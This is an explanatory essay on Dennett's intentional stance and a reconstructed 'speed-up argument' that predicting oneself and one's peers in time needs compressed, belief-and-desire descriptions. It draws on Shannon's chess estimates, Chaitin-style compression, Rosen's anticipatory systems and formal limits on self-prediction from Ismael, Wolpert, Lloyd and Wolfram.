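# Whether Intelligent Prediction Requires Compression: The Speed-Up Argument for the Intentional Stance and the Frame Problem

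## What are the intentional stance, compression and combinatorial explosion?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires such an agent would have in that position, and expects it to act on them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy. The speed-up argument combines it with two ideas from mathematics and computing. Compression means describing something in fewer bits than a complete listing would take. Combinatorial explosion occurs when the number of cases grows so fast that even a slightly larger problem has too many to check.

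The speed-up argument is roughly that an agent living among other agents can predict them in time to act only by using a compressed description of them, and that the description that works is in terms of beliefs and desires. The argument also bears on the frame problem, which in its broad form is the difficulty of using the relevant part of what one knows without first going through all the rest.

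### One chess computer, three stances

The target is the thing whose behaviour someone wants to predict. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) takes a chess-playing computer as the target and its human opponent as the predictor. The opponent can try to predict the computer's next move in three ways.

To predict the machine's reply from the physical stance, the opponent starts with its actual physical state and applies the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits until the machine prints a reply. This would work in principle, but nobody predicts a working computer this way because it has far too many physical variables to follow. People do take the physical stance when a machine fails for a simple reason, such as being unplugged or flooded. They can predict a malfunction only from this stance, unless the machine was designed to fail at a set time.

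Someone who takes the design stance ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that every part works as designed, so the prediction holds only as long as nothing breaks. An opponent who knew the program could work out the machine's reply by following the instructions by hand. The parts can be as large as units that generate strategies and units that test their consequences, or as small as transistors and switches, with multipliers and dividers in between.

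By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess and the machine's information about the board, and expecting the machine to make it. This assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and that the design is good enough to find the best move. A weakness in the program will therefore make the prediction wrong, and the stance provides no way to anticipate that weakness. The method also fails when the goals and information do not determine a single best move, or when the opponent plays too poorly to find it.

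Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They are predicting from the design stance. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the design no longer helps and the predictor has to go back to physics. One could also take the intentional stance and ascribe to the clock a belief that it is seven o'clock and a desire to wake its owner. The prediction would be correct, but the stance would add nothing. Dennett gives a sillier example, a lectern said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everybody already knew it would and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

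A person can play against a machine in the evening and repair it the next morning, switching stances without inconsistency. Dennett's wording changed on what the success of the intentional stance implies about its target. In 1971 he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and declined to say that it really has them. Ten years later he held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. The calculation that yields the prediction is the same on either view.

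### How an intentional prediction works

Predicting behavior from the intentional stance takes four steps. The predictor decides to treat the target as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what desires it ought to have on the same grounds, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. "Ought" here refers to what a properly functioning agent would believe and want in that position, not to what is morally right.

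A mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and a piece of cheese at a hole on the right. The predictor ascribes to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger. An agent with those beliefs and desires should go right, so the predictor expects the mouse to do so. Dennett remarks that this prediction draws on no knowledge of maze experiments or of how anyone may have trained the mouse.

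For less tidy cases, Dennett gives rules. The main rule for beliefs is to ascribe to the target all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. For example, a person sitting in a room could easily work out the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but normally has no interest in it and so has no belief about it. The rule ascribes slightly too much, since people forget things, even important ones. It also leaves out false beliefs, which the predictor must explain separately, mostly by citing true beliefs. Someone may believe a falsehood, for instance, because they correctly believe that Jones said it and that Jones is clever and not trying to deceive them. Dennett doubts that anyone could count beliefs, but guesses that if they could, fewer than ten per cent of a person's beliefs would need such an explanation.

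The predictor starts by attributing a short list of desires that need no further reason: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the target believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Highly specific desires are mostly attributed on the basis of speech. Nobody could ascribe to a diner the wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without hearing the order. The rules for attributing beliefs and desires depend on each other, since which beliefs are relevant depends on the target's desires, and what counts as a means depends on its beliefs.

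To decide how rational to assume the target is, Dennett starts with an ideal agent, which believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and then lowers the assumed rationality as the evidence requires. The ideal agent's beliefs have infinitely many implications, but he sees no practical difficulty in that, because the predictor cares only about those that matter to the target's current situation.

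Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, and the stance may narrow the prediction to those without showing which one the player will choose. It will not predict a stockbroker's exact trades, though it may support great confidence that the broker will not buy utilities today.

### Compression

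A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as whether a dot is black or white. To explain compression, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six small pictures, called frames and lettered A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed them all by one rule, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black. This produces five black squares separated by white gaps, a pattern Dennett calls *bar code*. The program also added varying amounts of noise. The squares are almost perfect in frame D, and nobody can see them in frame F.

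Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a person who cannot see it. A simple method is to list the colour of each dot in order. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits for any frame. Frame D can be described in a shorter message: ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in Dennett's paper, shows where the saving comes from and when it runs out. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the rule takes 100 bits to state, a frame with five exceptions takes 150 bits, and one with eighty takes 900, as many as the bit map. With a better code for the exceptions, a frame can have more of them and still take fewer bits than the bit map. When a quarter of the dots break the rule, there are about 2⁷²⁵ ways of placing the 225 exceptions, so identifying the right one takes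 about 725 bits, or 825 with the rule. When half the dots break it, the exceptions alone need about 895 bits, and adding the rule brings the total above 900. Frame F is such a case, so describing it as bar code with exceptions tends to take slightly more bits than the bit map.

Dennett bases his general criterion for a pattern on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Chaitin defines a series as random if and only if the smallest program that makes a computer produce it has about as many bits as the series itself. Dennett accordingly holds that data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found it. A series can therefore look patternless without being random. For example, the "random number generator" in an ordinary computer is a short subroutine, so the endless series it produces has a short description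 and is not random in Chaitin's sense.

Giving each frame a name and sending only "F" works for six frames, but a system that covers every possible frame needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, so a name takes as many bits as the bit map. A similar count limits compression in general. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so under any code, fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits. Nearly all possible frames are therefore close to incompressible, and the ones with bar code in them are rare exceptions.

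The compression so far is exact, so the receiver can rebuild every dot. Often only the general look matters, and then the message can be "bar code with 25% noise", with no list of exceptions. This description fits frames A and C, which a careful viewer can tell apart, and an enormous number of other frames. Replacing many detailed states with one summary is called coarse-graining. It makes the message very short but permanently loses information, because no receiver could reconstruct frame A from the summary.

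How much error to put up with is a practical question, and Dennett illustrates it with two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code, ignores the noise, and allows for a high rate of error when choosing the odds. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise. That makes for a more complicated description and an error rate of perhaps five per cent, and each prediction takes more work. Both of them can get rich, and Jones, with time for more bets, may do better. The choice between them depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the predictor can spare. (A count of bits measures only how long a description is; how long it takes to compute a prediction from it is a separate quantity.)

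### Combinatorial explosion

An agent with ten options at each step has a hundred possible sequences over two steps, a thousand over three, and a trillion (10¹²) over twelve. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs eleven and a half days to check them all. With thirteen steps it needs nearly four months, and with eighteen more than 31,000 years. Better hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times as fast can manage only three more steps in the same time.

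With *b* options at each of *n* steps, there are *b*ⁿ possible sequences, so the total grows exponentially with the number of steps. The effect of a small change in the number of options also grows with the number of steps. Having eleven options instead of ten roughly triples the total over 12 steps and multiplies it by more than 90,000 over 120. Dennett describes a similar effect in building intelligent machines, where ten per cent more inputs, or more words to recognise, tends to increase the system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude.

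The classic worked example is chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, considered a machine that would play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. He estimated that a typical position allows about thirty legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about a thousand possibilities. Forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon wrote that at one line per microsecond, the machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶. Storing the right reply to every position in advance is also impractical, because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

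Shannon proposed that a chess program look only a few moves ahead and then estimate the strength of the resulting position. Two moves for each side come to about 800,000 lines, which a computer can examine. The program scores the position at the end of each line, giving nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or a knight and one for a pawn, with small corrections for such things as weak pawns and freedom of movement. It then picks the move with the best result on the assumption that the opponent will always play for the lowest score. The score stands in for all the play that the program does not examine. Shannon acknowledged that it can be wrong, because the principles behind it are generalisations from many games, and a player could probably find a position that contradicts any one of them.

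## What is the speed-up argument?

A chess opponent waits while the machine works out its move. Most other things that an agent has to predict go on happening while it thinks, and the speed-up argument starts from that shortage of time. It has six steps:

1. To act well, an agent has to predict what would follow from each of its options.
2. The predictions have to arrive before the events, and there are several options to compare. The agent therefore needs a large speed-up, which is the ratio of the time the target takes to the time the predictor takes to predict it.
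3. When the target is the agent itself or a peer, the agent has no surplus of computing power over it. Full simulation, which means computing every step of the target at its most detailed level, then cannot supply the speed-up.
4. Only a compressed description of the target can supply it.
5. When the target is an agent, only a description in terms of beliefs and desires saves enough work and still predicts what the target will do.
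6. Any intelligent being must therefore take the intentional stance towards itself and its peers.

No single text seems to contain all six steps, so the list is a reconstruction. Step 6 is Dennett's conclusion in *True Believers*, which also contains the closest match for step 5. The idea of compression in step 4 comes from his *Real Patterns*. The closest match for steps 1 and 2 is a theory in biology about organisms that carry predictive models of their surroundings. Step 3 appears briefly in a 2021 internet forum discussion of Dennett.

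### How much speed-up an agent needs

Suppose a negotiator has six seconds to reply to an offer. There are ten possible replies, and the negotiator wants to predict how the other person would behave for a minute after each one. That means predicting 600 seconds of behaviour in six seconds, which requires a speed-up of 100. In general, an agent that predicts *H* seconds ahead for each of *k* options and has *D* seconds to decide needs a speed-up of *kH*/*D*.

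A predictor that ran exactly as fast as the other person would get through the first six seconds after one reply before time ran out, which is one per cent of the task. Working on all ten replies at once would take as much computing power as one prediction that runs a hundred times as fast as the other person, because each of the ten predictions would still have to run ten times as fast.

The speed-up grows quickly if the negotiator can change course along the way. With ten options at the start, ten more after 20 seconds and ten more after 40, there are 1,000 sequences. Many of them share a beginning, but even a predictor that computes each shared beginning only once has to compute 1,110 stretches of 20 seconds. That is 22,200 seconds of behaviour, a speed-up of 3,700. An agent that plans several steps ahead therefore also has to reduce the number of sequences it examines, as Shannon's chess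 program did by looking only a few moves ahead.

How much speed-up the agent needs also depends on the deadline. If the offer stays open overnight, the negotiator has eight hours to predict the same 600 seconds of behaviour, so the prediction could run 48 times more slowly than the events. Even a full simulation on equal hardware would finish in time. But if the offer is a ten-year contract, following a single option to its end overnight would require a speed-up of almost 11,000. Step 2 is therefore true of the many decisions that are rushed or have distant consequences, but not of all decisions.

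### Models that run ahead of their targets

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen put prediction of this kind at the centre of his account of living things. In *Anticipatory Systems*, drafted in 1979, Rosen (2012) wrote that an anticipatory system is, strictly speaking, one whose present changes depend on future circumstances. Scientists routinely refuse to consider such systems, because a cause would have to come after its effect. Rosen avoids this problem with a system that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and uses the predictions to control what it does now. The prediction exists in the present, so nothing acts backwards in time.

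Poli (2014), in *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*, describes the mechanism using a system S, a model M of that system, and a set of effectors E through which M can act on S. M has to change faster than S, so that anyone who looks at M learns about a later state of S. The designer divides the possible states of S into desirable and undesirable ones. The effectors do nothing until M enters an undesirable state, which means S is due to follow. They then steer S away before it gets there.

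For example, S could be a river, M a computer model that predicts the next 24 hours of flow in one hour, and E the gates of a dam. If the model shows the river over its banks late tonight, the operators open the gates this morning. This prevents the flood, so the prediction was about what would happen if the gates stayed shut. To choose among ten gate settings, the operators need ten such predictions, which at an hour each take up ten of the 24 hours.

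Poli assumes M's greater speed, and this is the only assumption he needs for the mechanism to work. The speed-up argument is about where that speed comes from, and a point of Rosen's that Poli also reports suggests an answer. A system uses only some of its variables in any one activity, so a model of that activity can leave out the rest and be simpler than a model of the whole system. The river model includes water levels and rainfall but leaves out the fish. The omitted variables are still connected to the included ones, so opening the gates may strand the fish. Poli concludes that acting on such a model will always have side effects, even if the model and the effectors are as good as they can be.

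Rosen's work gives some support to steps 1, 2 and 4 of the speed-up argument, but none to step 5. He held that much, if not most, biological behaviour relies on predictive models, at every level from molecules to whole organisms. That is a claim about what organisms do, whereas step 1 is about what any agent has to do to act well. Rosen also left room for reactive systems, which correct problems only after they occur, and he meant his theory to extend the study of such systems, not to replace it. His models don't have to mention beliefs or desires either. A molecular process that prepares a cell for a change in its surroundings would count, and it can be described without the intentional stance.

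### Targets that are as fast as the predictor

The operators of the dam can buy a faster computer, and the river will not speed up in response. A person who wants to predict another person has one brain to do it with, and the target has one too. If a full simulation of the target takes at least as many operations as the target's brain performs, the speed-up is at most one, and that assumes the predictor does nothing else in the meantime. Predicting oneself is harder still, because the simulation has to run inside the thing it simulates. (Whether this can be proved, and under what assumptions, is a separate matter.)

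An agent has reason to predict itself as well as others. A negotiator deciding whether to promise delivery by March needs to know whether they would keep the promise, which depends on what they would want and believe in February.

On equal hardware, a speed-up of 100 means that the predictor performs one operation for every hundred that the target performs, and still reaches the right answer or nearly the right one. This is the compression that step 4 requires, though here it reduces the number of operations, not the number of bits as in the dot examples.

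The forum post *how are simulators and agents related* suggests, in a single sentence, that "perhaps" many of the hardest and most relevant predictions animals make are about other animals. This is partly because of the time pressure of dealing with something that acts about as fast as they do, and partly because of what the post calls the "compact complexity" of agents. The suggestion does not include the further claims that an animal can make these predictions only from a compressed description, or that the description has to be intentional.

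### The Martians and the prediction contest

Dennett reached his conclusion by considering an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars, and people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians don't need the intentional stance or even the design stance. They see Wall Street as swarms of subatomic particles rather than brokers, buildings and bids, and they can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance, then people seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with human limitations.

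Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements by other people would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who does not see that these are all ways of ordering 500 shares has missed the pattern. Similarly, Dennett argued, nobody understands an engine without realising that various devices can serve as its spark plugs.

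He then has a Martian and a human compete to predict the same events. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. Her side of the conversation makes it clear that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate the entire journey, including how the car slows down at a junction five miles away and avoids a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the human did none of those calculations and still knew that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car.

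Dennett points out a flaw in the story, which is that a Martian who bets with an Earthling is already treating one human being as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett suggests a repair, in which the Earthling learns Martian and competes in disguise, but he worries that this would obscure the moral. The moral is that no intelligent being can avoid taking the intentional stance towards itself and its fellow intelligent beings. The Martians might fail to recognise people as intentional systems, but they would still have to have the concept, because they would need it for themselves.

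When Dennett gave the lecture at Oxford, an audience member objected that a Martian who included the Earthling in the physical calculations would not be surprised, since those calculations would also yield the Earthling's answer. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled by how a piece of machinery with so little information about the journey could produce a true sentence about how it would end.

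Both contestants in this story finish before the car arrives. Dennett draws attention to how much information each one needs, so the contest has more to do with compression than with speed. The story is also weak evidence that the compression has to be intentional. A Martian who followed every particle in an alarm clock would be just as puzzled by someone who could tell from the dial when it would ring, and that person would be using the design stance.

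Another example in the same essay gives step 5 stronger support. Suppose the US secretary of state announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet anyone can predict dozens of consequences. The president will meet the cabinet and relieve the secretary of his duties during investigations, journalists will write about the news conference, and readers will write letters to the editor. Dennett holds that no imaginable practical extension of physics or biology would predict this chain of events under any description. If so, the intentional stance is the only method available to people at present. But he allows that there may some day be other strategies for predicting behaviour. The "only" in step 5 has to cover every possible method and every possible intelligent being, which is much more than he claims.

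### Why Dennett thought the stance unavoidable

Dennett's reasons for his conclusion are not about speed. He grants that one can take the physical stance towards an intelligent being, including oneself, but he thinks one cannot take only that stance. His example, which he credits to the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, is someone who wants to learn what others know. To learn from people's remarks, one has to take the remarks as expressing what they believe, and calculating how their vocal cords will move does not involve doing that. Dennett adds that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate view themselves as intentional systems. He does not explain why, but he may think that making a prediction means taking oneself to believe something about the future.

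Speed could hardly have been the reason in this story, since Dennett had given the Martians as much of it as they could want. They predict Wall Street days ahead by brute calculation and still, according to him, have to regard themselves as having beliefs and desires. (He took up time pressure elsewhere, in connection with the frame problem.)

The speed-up argument gives a different reason, which applies when nobody is trying to learn from anyone else. A driver who needs to know whether the van ahead is about to turn does not need to know what else the van's driver knows. The argument also fits the Martians rather well. They have far more computing power than people but no more than one another, so they could go on predicting people particle by particle but would need some compressed description of their fellow Martians and themselves. Dennett likewise held that the Martians could avoid taking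 the intentional stance toward people, but not toward one another or themselves.

Resting the conclusion on speed has two drawbacks. First, if the intentional stance is unavoidable because time is short, anyone with time to spare can avoid it, like the negotiator with a whole night to consider a minute's behaviour. More computing power would make no difference if the stance were unavoidable because of what it is to predict or to learn from someone. Second, if some other compressed description were fast and accurate enough, a being short of time could use that instead. The argument from speed has to rule out every such alternative, but the argument from learning does not, because someone who wants to find out what another person believes is already asking about beliefs.

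In a note, Dennett considers beings that have no use for communicating, predicting or observing. They might be marvellous and invulnerable, he writes, but he cannot see what would lead anyone to call them intelligent. Step 1 of the speed-up argument would not apply to such beings, because something that cannot be harmed has little need to predict anything. Dennett excludes them by appealing to the meaning of "intelligent". That is reasonable as an account of how people use the word, but it makes the link between intelligence and prediction partly a matter of definition. It also does not address the more ordinary case of a being that can be harmed and does predict, but seldom needs to do so quickly.

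### The version of 2021

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) comes closer to the speed-up argument than Dennett's *True Believers* does. This post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems safe, summarises Dennett's essay to clarify what it means to call an AI system an agent. On this reading, whether something is an agent depends on who is observing it, but how well a given observer can predict it from the intentional stance is an objective matter. Beliefs and desires correspond to patterns in behaviour, and these patterns are remarkable because they predict so much for how simple they are.

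In the footnotes, jbkjr describes this as compression. "Agent" and "tree" are both useful compressive encodings of patterns in the world, and different minds might encode the same pattern differently. jbkjr also suspects that it would be very difficult to build a highly intelligent predictor that never models people as agents. The reason given is that this pattern compresses the data so well that the system would discover it, at least until it became clever enough to model people as collections of cells, which would put it in the Martians' position.

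The post also applies the intentional stance to oneself. According to jbkjr, a person's sense of being an agent must come from some part of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts, or towards the mind as a whole. Introspection would then be a component summarising what the rest of the mind is doing. The author offers this account to dissolve a confusion about agency and cites no experiments for it.

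jbkjr mentions time only once, in a parenthetical remark that even someone who understood a system's mechanics perfectly might keep using the intentional model for efficient inference or for acting in real time. This is the idea behind the speed-up argument, because it gives a reason to take the stance that doesn't depend on ignorance. But jbkjr claims only that such a person might find the stance convenient.

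*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) also treats the stance as compression. Hallgren argues that attributing features such as memory to a target is a form of cognitive compression that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context. This agrees with step 4 but fits poorly with step 5. If the choice depends on the context, another compression may do better in some contexts, but the speed-up argument requires that none ever does when the target is a peer.

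The clearest statement of step 3 is in a comment by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, under jbkjr's post. Shah was summarising the post for a newsletter and wanted to explain how people can see themselves as agents if agency depends on the observer. The explanation is that one part of a person's cognition models the whole. Shah noted that a system usually cannot model itself in full, so it makes a lot of sense for it to use the intentional stance as an approximation. He doesn't say why it should use that approximation rather than another. His argument also concerns how much detail a model can hold rather than how quickly it runs, so it would apply even to a system with unlimited time.

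Shah also doubted the post's claim in one respect. Arguments about AI risk depend on what a system will do in circumstances unlike any that people have observed, and Shah doubted that the intentional stance can support such predictions by itself. We would need some further reason to expect the system to keep behaving like an agent with the goals we attribute to it. The same difficulty arises for step 5, which requires that the compressed description still predict. An agent comparing ten options needs to know how its peers would respond to each, and some of those options may be things nobody has tried on these peers before.

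## Why can an agent not simulate itself and its peers in full?

Step 3 of the speed-up argument is that full simulation is too slow when the target is the agent itself or a peer, because a predictor that repeats every step of an equally fast target cannot finish before the target does.

This count assumes that the predictor follows the target step by step, so it doesn't rule out a better method. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have proved more general limits on prediction, which come from the size of the predictor, self-reference and time.

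### Size

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She is part of that world and smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. A complete model would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is.

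The counting argument for the limit on compressing the dot pictures applies here too. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory would need all 1,000 to record which of its possible states it is in, leaving no room to calculate anything from the record.

Complete self-simulation is even harder if it must run faster than real time. If Emmy ran a complete simulation of herself at twice her own speed, the simulated Emmy would be running the same simulation at twice her speed, which is four times the real Emmy's. Twenty levels down, the simulation would have to run about a million times as fast as Emmy, and no finite machine can do this because there would be no last level.

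An agent can still know its own design exactly. A machine with a billion bits of memory has room for the million-bit program that runs it, and programmers know how to write a program that contains its own text. The limit applies to a record of everything the machine is doing at the moment.

Size is also a weaker obstacle to simulating a peer, because the peer is not inside the agent. An agent with as much memory as its peer would need all of it to store the peer's state, but it could use a notebook or a disk instead. The simulation would then be slow but possible.

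AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the standard mathematical ideal of an agent. It avoids the problem of size by being more powerful than its world. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the best expected results, but no program can compute AIXI itself. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, this approach fails if the environment contains a second AIXI. No program could generate such an environment, so the first AIXI does not consider it.

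### A chooser that does the opposite

Self-reference causes trouble even for a predictor with unlimited memory and speed. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. The box takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, and flashes the other. If a predictor has to tell the box at 11:59 which light will flash at noon, its prediction will be wrong.

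1. If the predictor announces green, the box flashes red and the prediction is false.
2. If the predictor announces red, the box flashes green and the prediction is false.
3. The predictor has no other answer to give, so every prediction it can announce is false.

The box needs only a sensor and a switch, so anyone could simulate it. An onlooker who hears the predictor announce green knows the box will flash red. The predictor knows this too and could write "red" in a sealed envelope, but it can't give the box a true prediction. The argument therefore limits what a predictor can reveal to its target, not what it can simulate. More computing power doesn't help, Ismael explains, because the announcement will always be one of the causes of the flash.

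An agent that predicts its own choice knows the prediction before it acts, so the prediction can affect the choice. An agent determined to prove itself wrong cannot predict its choice correctly, but few agents want to do that. A negotiator who predicts delivery by March, for example, may work harder to meet that date after making the prediction.

Early versions of the argument do not need a target that does the opposite of what is predicted. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical system faces two obstacles in predicting itself. Takács calls them physical and logical in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. The physical obstacle resembles the problem of size, because a predictor cannot hold enough information about itself or describe its own act of describing. The logical obstacle draws on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some truths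 unproved. Popper inferred that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. This is a rather special failure, and a designer could avoid it by making the computer return an error message for such questions.

Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain, published his version in 1960. He imagined a scientist who observes someone's brain and works out what that person is about to decide. If the person comes to believe the prediction, their brain changes, and the prediction no longer describes it. The scientist can try to allow for this by calculating a state that already includes the belief. But that description is correct only if the person believes it, so someone who rejects it is not making a mistake. MacKay concluded that no complete description of the brain has a claim on the person's assent before the decision.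 His argument is much weaker against rough predictions. "You will have lunch today" may well come true whether or not the person believes it. (Dennett learned of this puzzle from MacKay and discussed it in his book *Elbow Room*, according to Ismael.)

### When the predictor keeps quiet

Keeping a prediction secret prevents the box with the two lights from proving it wrong, but Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that secrecy does not stop a chooser who can work out the prediction without being told. This chooser has at least two options, wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows all the predictor's data and has time to calculate what follows from them. If the data imply that the chooser will take option A, the chooser works this out and takes another option. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

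In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument rests on an unstated premise, assumed without giving a reason, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to finish its calculation, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too weak. The chooser needs enough to repeat that calculation. But the amount each needs depends on how much computing the other does.

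Suppose the chooser has time for a million operations and the predictor for a billion. The predictor may be able to work through everything the chooser will do, including its unfinished attempt to repeat the prediction, and predict the choice correctly. If the chooser has a trillion operations instead, it may repeat the whole calculation and do the opposite of what was predicted. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be a chooser it fails to predict, and that for any given chooser there could be a predictor that succeeds. They see no reason to believe in a chooser that every possible predictor would fail to predict.

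This is useful for step 3 because it makes successful prediction depend on relative computing power. A predictor can succeed even against a contrary target if it keeps its prediction secret and can calculate far more than the target. Peers cannot count on having that advantage over each other.

### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives the most general result about self-reference. The result requires no contrary chooser, and it covers observation and memory as well as prediction. Wolpert starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. Any device that answers questions has a setup, which includes its programming and the question being asked, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Because the device is part of the universe, its setup *X*(*u*) and its conclusion *Y*(*u*) are both facts about the history *u*. The device can infer a quantity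 if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, there is a setup that guarantees the right conclusion in every history containing that setup.

The device cannot correctly answer whether its own conclusion will be no. If it concludes yes, the right answer was no, and if it concludes no, the right answer was yes. This holds however the device is set up, so every device has at least one question it cannot reliably answer.

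Wolpert shows that a question the device must answer wrongly can be about the outside world. Using the laws of physics, we can list every state the universe could be in at one o'clock if the device shows yes at noon. We then ask the device at noon whether the universe will be in a state not on that list at one o'clock. If it shows yes, the universe will be in a listed state, so the answer is wrong. If it shows no, the universe will be in an unlisted state, so the answer is wrong again. The device fails even if it has infinite computing power or a programmer has entered the correct answer beforehand.

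*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) considers adding a second device to answer the question the first cannot answer, and an overseer to choose between them. It treats the combination as one larger device, which has an unanswerable question of its own.

This proves that no device can answer every question. Wolpert also proves that for any one quantity, some device could infer it, so ordinary questions about what a neighbour will do are not in general unanswerable. For peers he proves a stronger result: two devices cannot both infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. One of them might still infer the other, and the theorem does not cover a device that is right 99 per cent of the time. None of this depends on speed, since a device that answered after the event would have the same limit.

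### Decisions without a shortcut

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, does concern speed. It shows that for a time limit of *T* steps, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in about *T*² steps but that no program can solve in *T*. Some computations therefore cannot be sped up substantially.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the proof to "deciders". A decider takes in information, processes it and gives a decision. Examples include a thermostat and a dog choosing whether to fight or flee. Lloyd gives every decider a limit of *T* steps, where *T* may grow with the length of the problem and of the decider's own description. If a decider hasn't answered within the limit, he counts its answer as no. He then asks whether some general method could predict every decider's answer to every problem within the same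 limit.

Suppose there were such a method. We could then number all the deciders and all the problems, and build a new decider called *g*. When *g* receives problem 1, it uses the method to find decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. It does the same with problem 2 and decider 2, and so on. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so *g* also finishes within the limit. It must therefore be on the list, say as decider 58. But then on problem 58, *g* gives the opposite of its own answer. This is a contradiction, so there is no such method.

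Someone with more time can still predict the decisions by running each decider until it answers or reaches its time limit. Without a time limit, even this method fails, because Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves, and concludes that they take longer to answer questions about their own decisions than to make those decisions.

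Lloyd proves that any method that can predict every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. In his summary he claims more than this, writing that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. A decider that counts to a billion and then says yes is slow, but anyone who has read its program can predict its answer immediately. Lloyd himself gives a better counterexample. His wife always knew what he would order at the Santa Fe restaurant where they had lunch for years, even though he studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible before ordering the same half plate of chile rellenos.

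The time hierarchy theorem also does not rule out a table of answers worked out in advance. If a target only ever meets a limited number of situations, someone could store its response to each and look up the right one. Combinatorial explosion, rather than the theorem, makes this hopeless when the target is a person, since 300 yes-or-no features of a situation already give about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

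### Wolfram's irreducible processes

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, makes the broader claim that some processes can't be predicted by a shortcut. Kepler's laws are a shortcut because they give the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting it takes a nearly perfect simulation of every detail. His examples are cellular automata, in which a fixed rule turns each row of cells into the next. If an automaton is irreducible, the only way to find row 1,000 is to compute the 999 rows before it.

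Wolfram suspects that human brains are irreducible too, and that this explains why people seem to have free will. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that he gives no exact definition. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, which counts a function *f* as irreducible if every efficient program for *f*(*n*) essentially has to compute *f*(1) to *f*(*n* − 1) as well. It is unclear how many functions meet this definition, and nobody has shown that a brain does. (Whether a coarse-grained summary of an irreducible process can run ahead of it is a further question.)

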